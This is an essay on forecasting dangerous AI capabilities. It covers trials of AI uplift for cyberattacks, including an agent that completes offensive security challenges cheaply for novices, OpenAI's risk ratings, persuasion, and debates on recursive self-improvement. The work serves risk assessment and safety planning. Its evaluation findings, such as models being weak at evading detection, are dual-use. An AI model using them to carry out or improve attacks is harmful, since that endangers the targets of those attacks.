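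The same rise can matter a great deal to someone who uses the AI. If the AI could do each checkable step only half the time, it would complete the project about 1% of the time alone and 12.5% of the time with the skilled person's help. Raising its success rate on those steps from 50% to 95% adds seven percentage points to its chance of completing the project alone and 73 to its chance with help.

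Uplift also depends on what the person could already do. An expert who succeeds at each checkable step 90% of the time without AI would complete the project 73% of the time, so the AI adds only 13 percentage points. Someone with good judgment but weak technical skills gains far more. A novice who lacks both judgment and technical skills may do no better than the AI working alone.

Forecasts should therefore treat autonomous action and uplift separately. The low figure for autonomous action doesn't always mean the risk is low, because an attacker can use the AI against many targets. This strategy works only if attempts are cheap and failures are independent, which is more plausible for poorly protected computer networks than for laboratory work.

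A real model, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026, fitted the example fairly well. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that it was strong on short, well-defined security tasks but weak at long-term planning and avoiding detection. It completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's benchmark of longer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such tests can understate the risk, because an AI may fail at a point that a person could easily get past.

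*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also separates uplift from autonomy in hacking. But it estimates uplift by having agents attempt Cybench tasks alone, which measures autonomy on short tasks. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have an AI with people who don't.

### RAND's trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such an experiment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three chains of security challenges, with each chain representing an attack from start to finish.

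Access to AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a whole chain, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for participants with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them start an attack more than it helped them complete one.

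The trial was too small to rule out substantial uplift. If novices made up half the sample, there were about 40 in each group, and the margin of error on an 18-point difference would be roughly 20 points either way. The models' safeguards also hindered participants, which would not happen to an attacker with an unrestricted model. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts.

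The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running publicly available models from early 2026. The trial's participants had been given eight hours, but Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people instructing it used no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

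The models in the later experiment were newer, and they worked as agents that could run their own commands, whereas participants in the earlier one had used chatbots. RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. One model also built on progress that another model had left on a target, so at least one result was easier to achieve than it should have been.

Even so, a forecast based on the trial that novices would struggle for years would have been wrong within months, because agents removed the need for a person to understand and carry out the AI's suggestions. But the challenges had definite answers and no active defenders. In the five-step example, they tested mainly the three checkable steps. A real attacker must also choose a worthwhile target, avoid detection and profit from the break-in, and neither experiment measured how well AI could do those things.

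### Why biology came before hacking

OpenAI treated a model as high-risk in biology before it treated one as high-risk in hacking. That order is unexpected if AI improves fastest in fields where results can be checked quickly, because a laboratory procedure can take weeks and a failed experiment may not show which step went wrong.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and decided to treat it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes the company's first launch with a High rating in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that launch on 5 February 2026, less than seven months after the launch of ChatGPT agent.

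The biology and cybersecurity thresholds measure different things. A model counts as High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, as Fortune (2025) explained. Irregular describes the cybersecurity rating as a cautious response to signs that a model might remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. A model could reach the biology threshold by explaining and troubleshooting while a person did the laboratory work. Developers can test much of that knowledge with written questions and an answer key. Slow experiments would hold back an AI that only gives advice much less than one that had to do the whole job.

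Both times, OpenAI said it was being cautious and lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted that the July model performed about as well as earlier ones on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. A company may reasonably act sooner in biology because a mistake there could kill far more people. The dates of the ratings therefore partly reflect how much risk OpenAI would accept in each field.

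In late 2024, OpenAI rated its models Medium in biology and Low in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating then rose to High in little more than a year, while the biology rating rose from Medium to High. Counted in levels, biology was ahead but cybersecurity moved faster, which is what we would expect if the checkability thesis is right. This is only weak support, because the levels aren't equal steps and OpenAI revised its framework in the meantime.

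Forecasters in the 2024–25 survey gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from Low to Medium in 2025, and a 30% chance that the biology rating would rise from Medium to High. Both happened. Epoch AI concluded that people had underestimated how much models could help non-experts in biology. But the biology question depended on OpenAI's decision to change the rating, not on a measurement of what novices could do, so it is a poor test of whether the forecasters were wrong about the science.

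Conditional questions can separate these issues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports experts' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. They gave one estimate with no assumption about AI, and others assuming that AI would enable 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. If a trial later shows what AI enables non-experts to do, forecasters can use the estimate that fits the result.

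### Persuasion

Persuasion depends heavily on judgment, but developers can measure some of its effects quickly by asking people for their opinions before and after a model argues with them. Liu and colleagues used the even quicker method of testing persuasion on other AI models, and found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. It is uncertain whether this result applies to people, because an AI audience could reward arguments that work only on AI models.

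Developers also have plenty of data on which answers people prefer, including votes on Chatbot Arena. Training on this data could make models more persuasive even if nobody intended it. It takes longer to find out whether a changed opinion lasts or affects what someone does.

The forecasting record is no help with persuasion. Respondents to the 2024–25 survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI's persuasion rating would rise to High, but the company removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Yet many of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected deception, including deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future cybercrime losses, so a forecaster who tracked only exploit benchmarks could miss much of the financial damage.

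### Does the leap in mathematics foretell one in AI research?

AI research includes experiments that a machine can score and decisions about direction that may take months to prove right or wrong. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argued on 13 November that the experiments a machine can score will be enough. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

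Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replied that it had solved the prize problem without those abilities.

Patel also thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a new concept can matter more to them than many proofs. AI companies mainly want methods that make models better, even if no one understands why they work. A system that keeps combining known ideas and testing the results could therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year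 earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

The researcher Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it, and that defining one the AI can't game is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replied that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Patel added that a method invented for one measure often helps with others. For example, researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for text and images generally.

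This answers part of Wu's objection. Predicting unseen text is an excellent way to check one stage of training, but it doesn't show whether a model is honest or chooses good research projects. Most of Patel's evidence also comes from well-defined tasks. On TASTE, models remained poor at choosing between research proposals. Patel's best reply is that cheap experiments can partly replace choosing well, since an AI that can test a hundred ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. That is persuasive for small experiments, but much less so for a training run that takes months and uses much of a company's computing power.

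The two guests in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026) disagreed about the chance of a self-reinforcing explosion in AI progress within three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's main objection is not that AI will be bad at experiments. It is that the evidence doesn't show that better AI could keep accelerating research with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data. Suppose checkable work takes up 80% of research time, and AI makes it ten times as fast while the rest stays the same. Research as a whole then becomes

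1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast, and no improvement in the checkable work alone could make it more than five times as fast. Erdil described an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold acceleration. For that, the work that AI can't speed up would have to be less than 5% of the total.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. If they replace slow decisions with many fast experiments, the 20% shrinks, roughly as Patel expects. Mathematics is weak evidence on this point because confirming a proof does not require a large training run. It is good evidence that AI will soon do much of the checkable work in AI research, but it does not show how much the rest will slow progress.

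### Early warning signs

If fast checking tends to come before fast progress, a new tool for checking results quickly in a hazardous field could serve as a warning. The tool might be a simulator that accurately predicts experimental results, or an automated laboratory that runs and scores experiments without people. This warning could come before any model is good at the task, whereas a benchmark shows a danger only once models have begun to make progress.

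Treating each new checker as a warning sign would also produce many false alarms. Researchers build simulators mainly for useful work, and Tesla's self-driving system did not improve quickly even though its performance was easy to check. A new checker is therefore a reason to start testing models in that field, but it is not evidence that they are about to become dangerous.

Partial progress, like the slow rise in OpenAI's experiment with 14 requirements, is a more specific sign. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on measuring bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. In the five-step example, improving one judgment-heavy step from 30% to 60% doubles the AI's chance of completing the project alone. Evaluators who record where people still have to step in would notice such a change sooner than those who track an average score.

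Companies' safety frameworks, their policies for handling severe risks, make little provision for such signs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

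Stelling and colleagues recommend linking each measure of risk to a required level of protection, so that reaching a set level of risk triggers the matching safeguards. A company could include new checkers among those measures and respond to them with more testing. OpenAI's cautious High ratings come close to this approach, because the company switched on safeguards before it had definitive evidence of danger. But a company that decides case by case could also wait for such evidence. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which may encourage them to promise little.

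How early a warning must come depends on how long the safeguards take to build. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a company that needed a year to prepare for a model with an eight-hour horizon would have to start when the horizon was about 80 minutes. A new checker might give more warning than that, but no one appears to have systematically recorded how long AI took to become capable after past checkers appeared.
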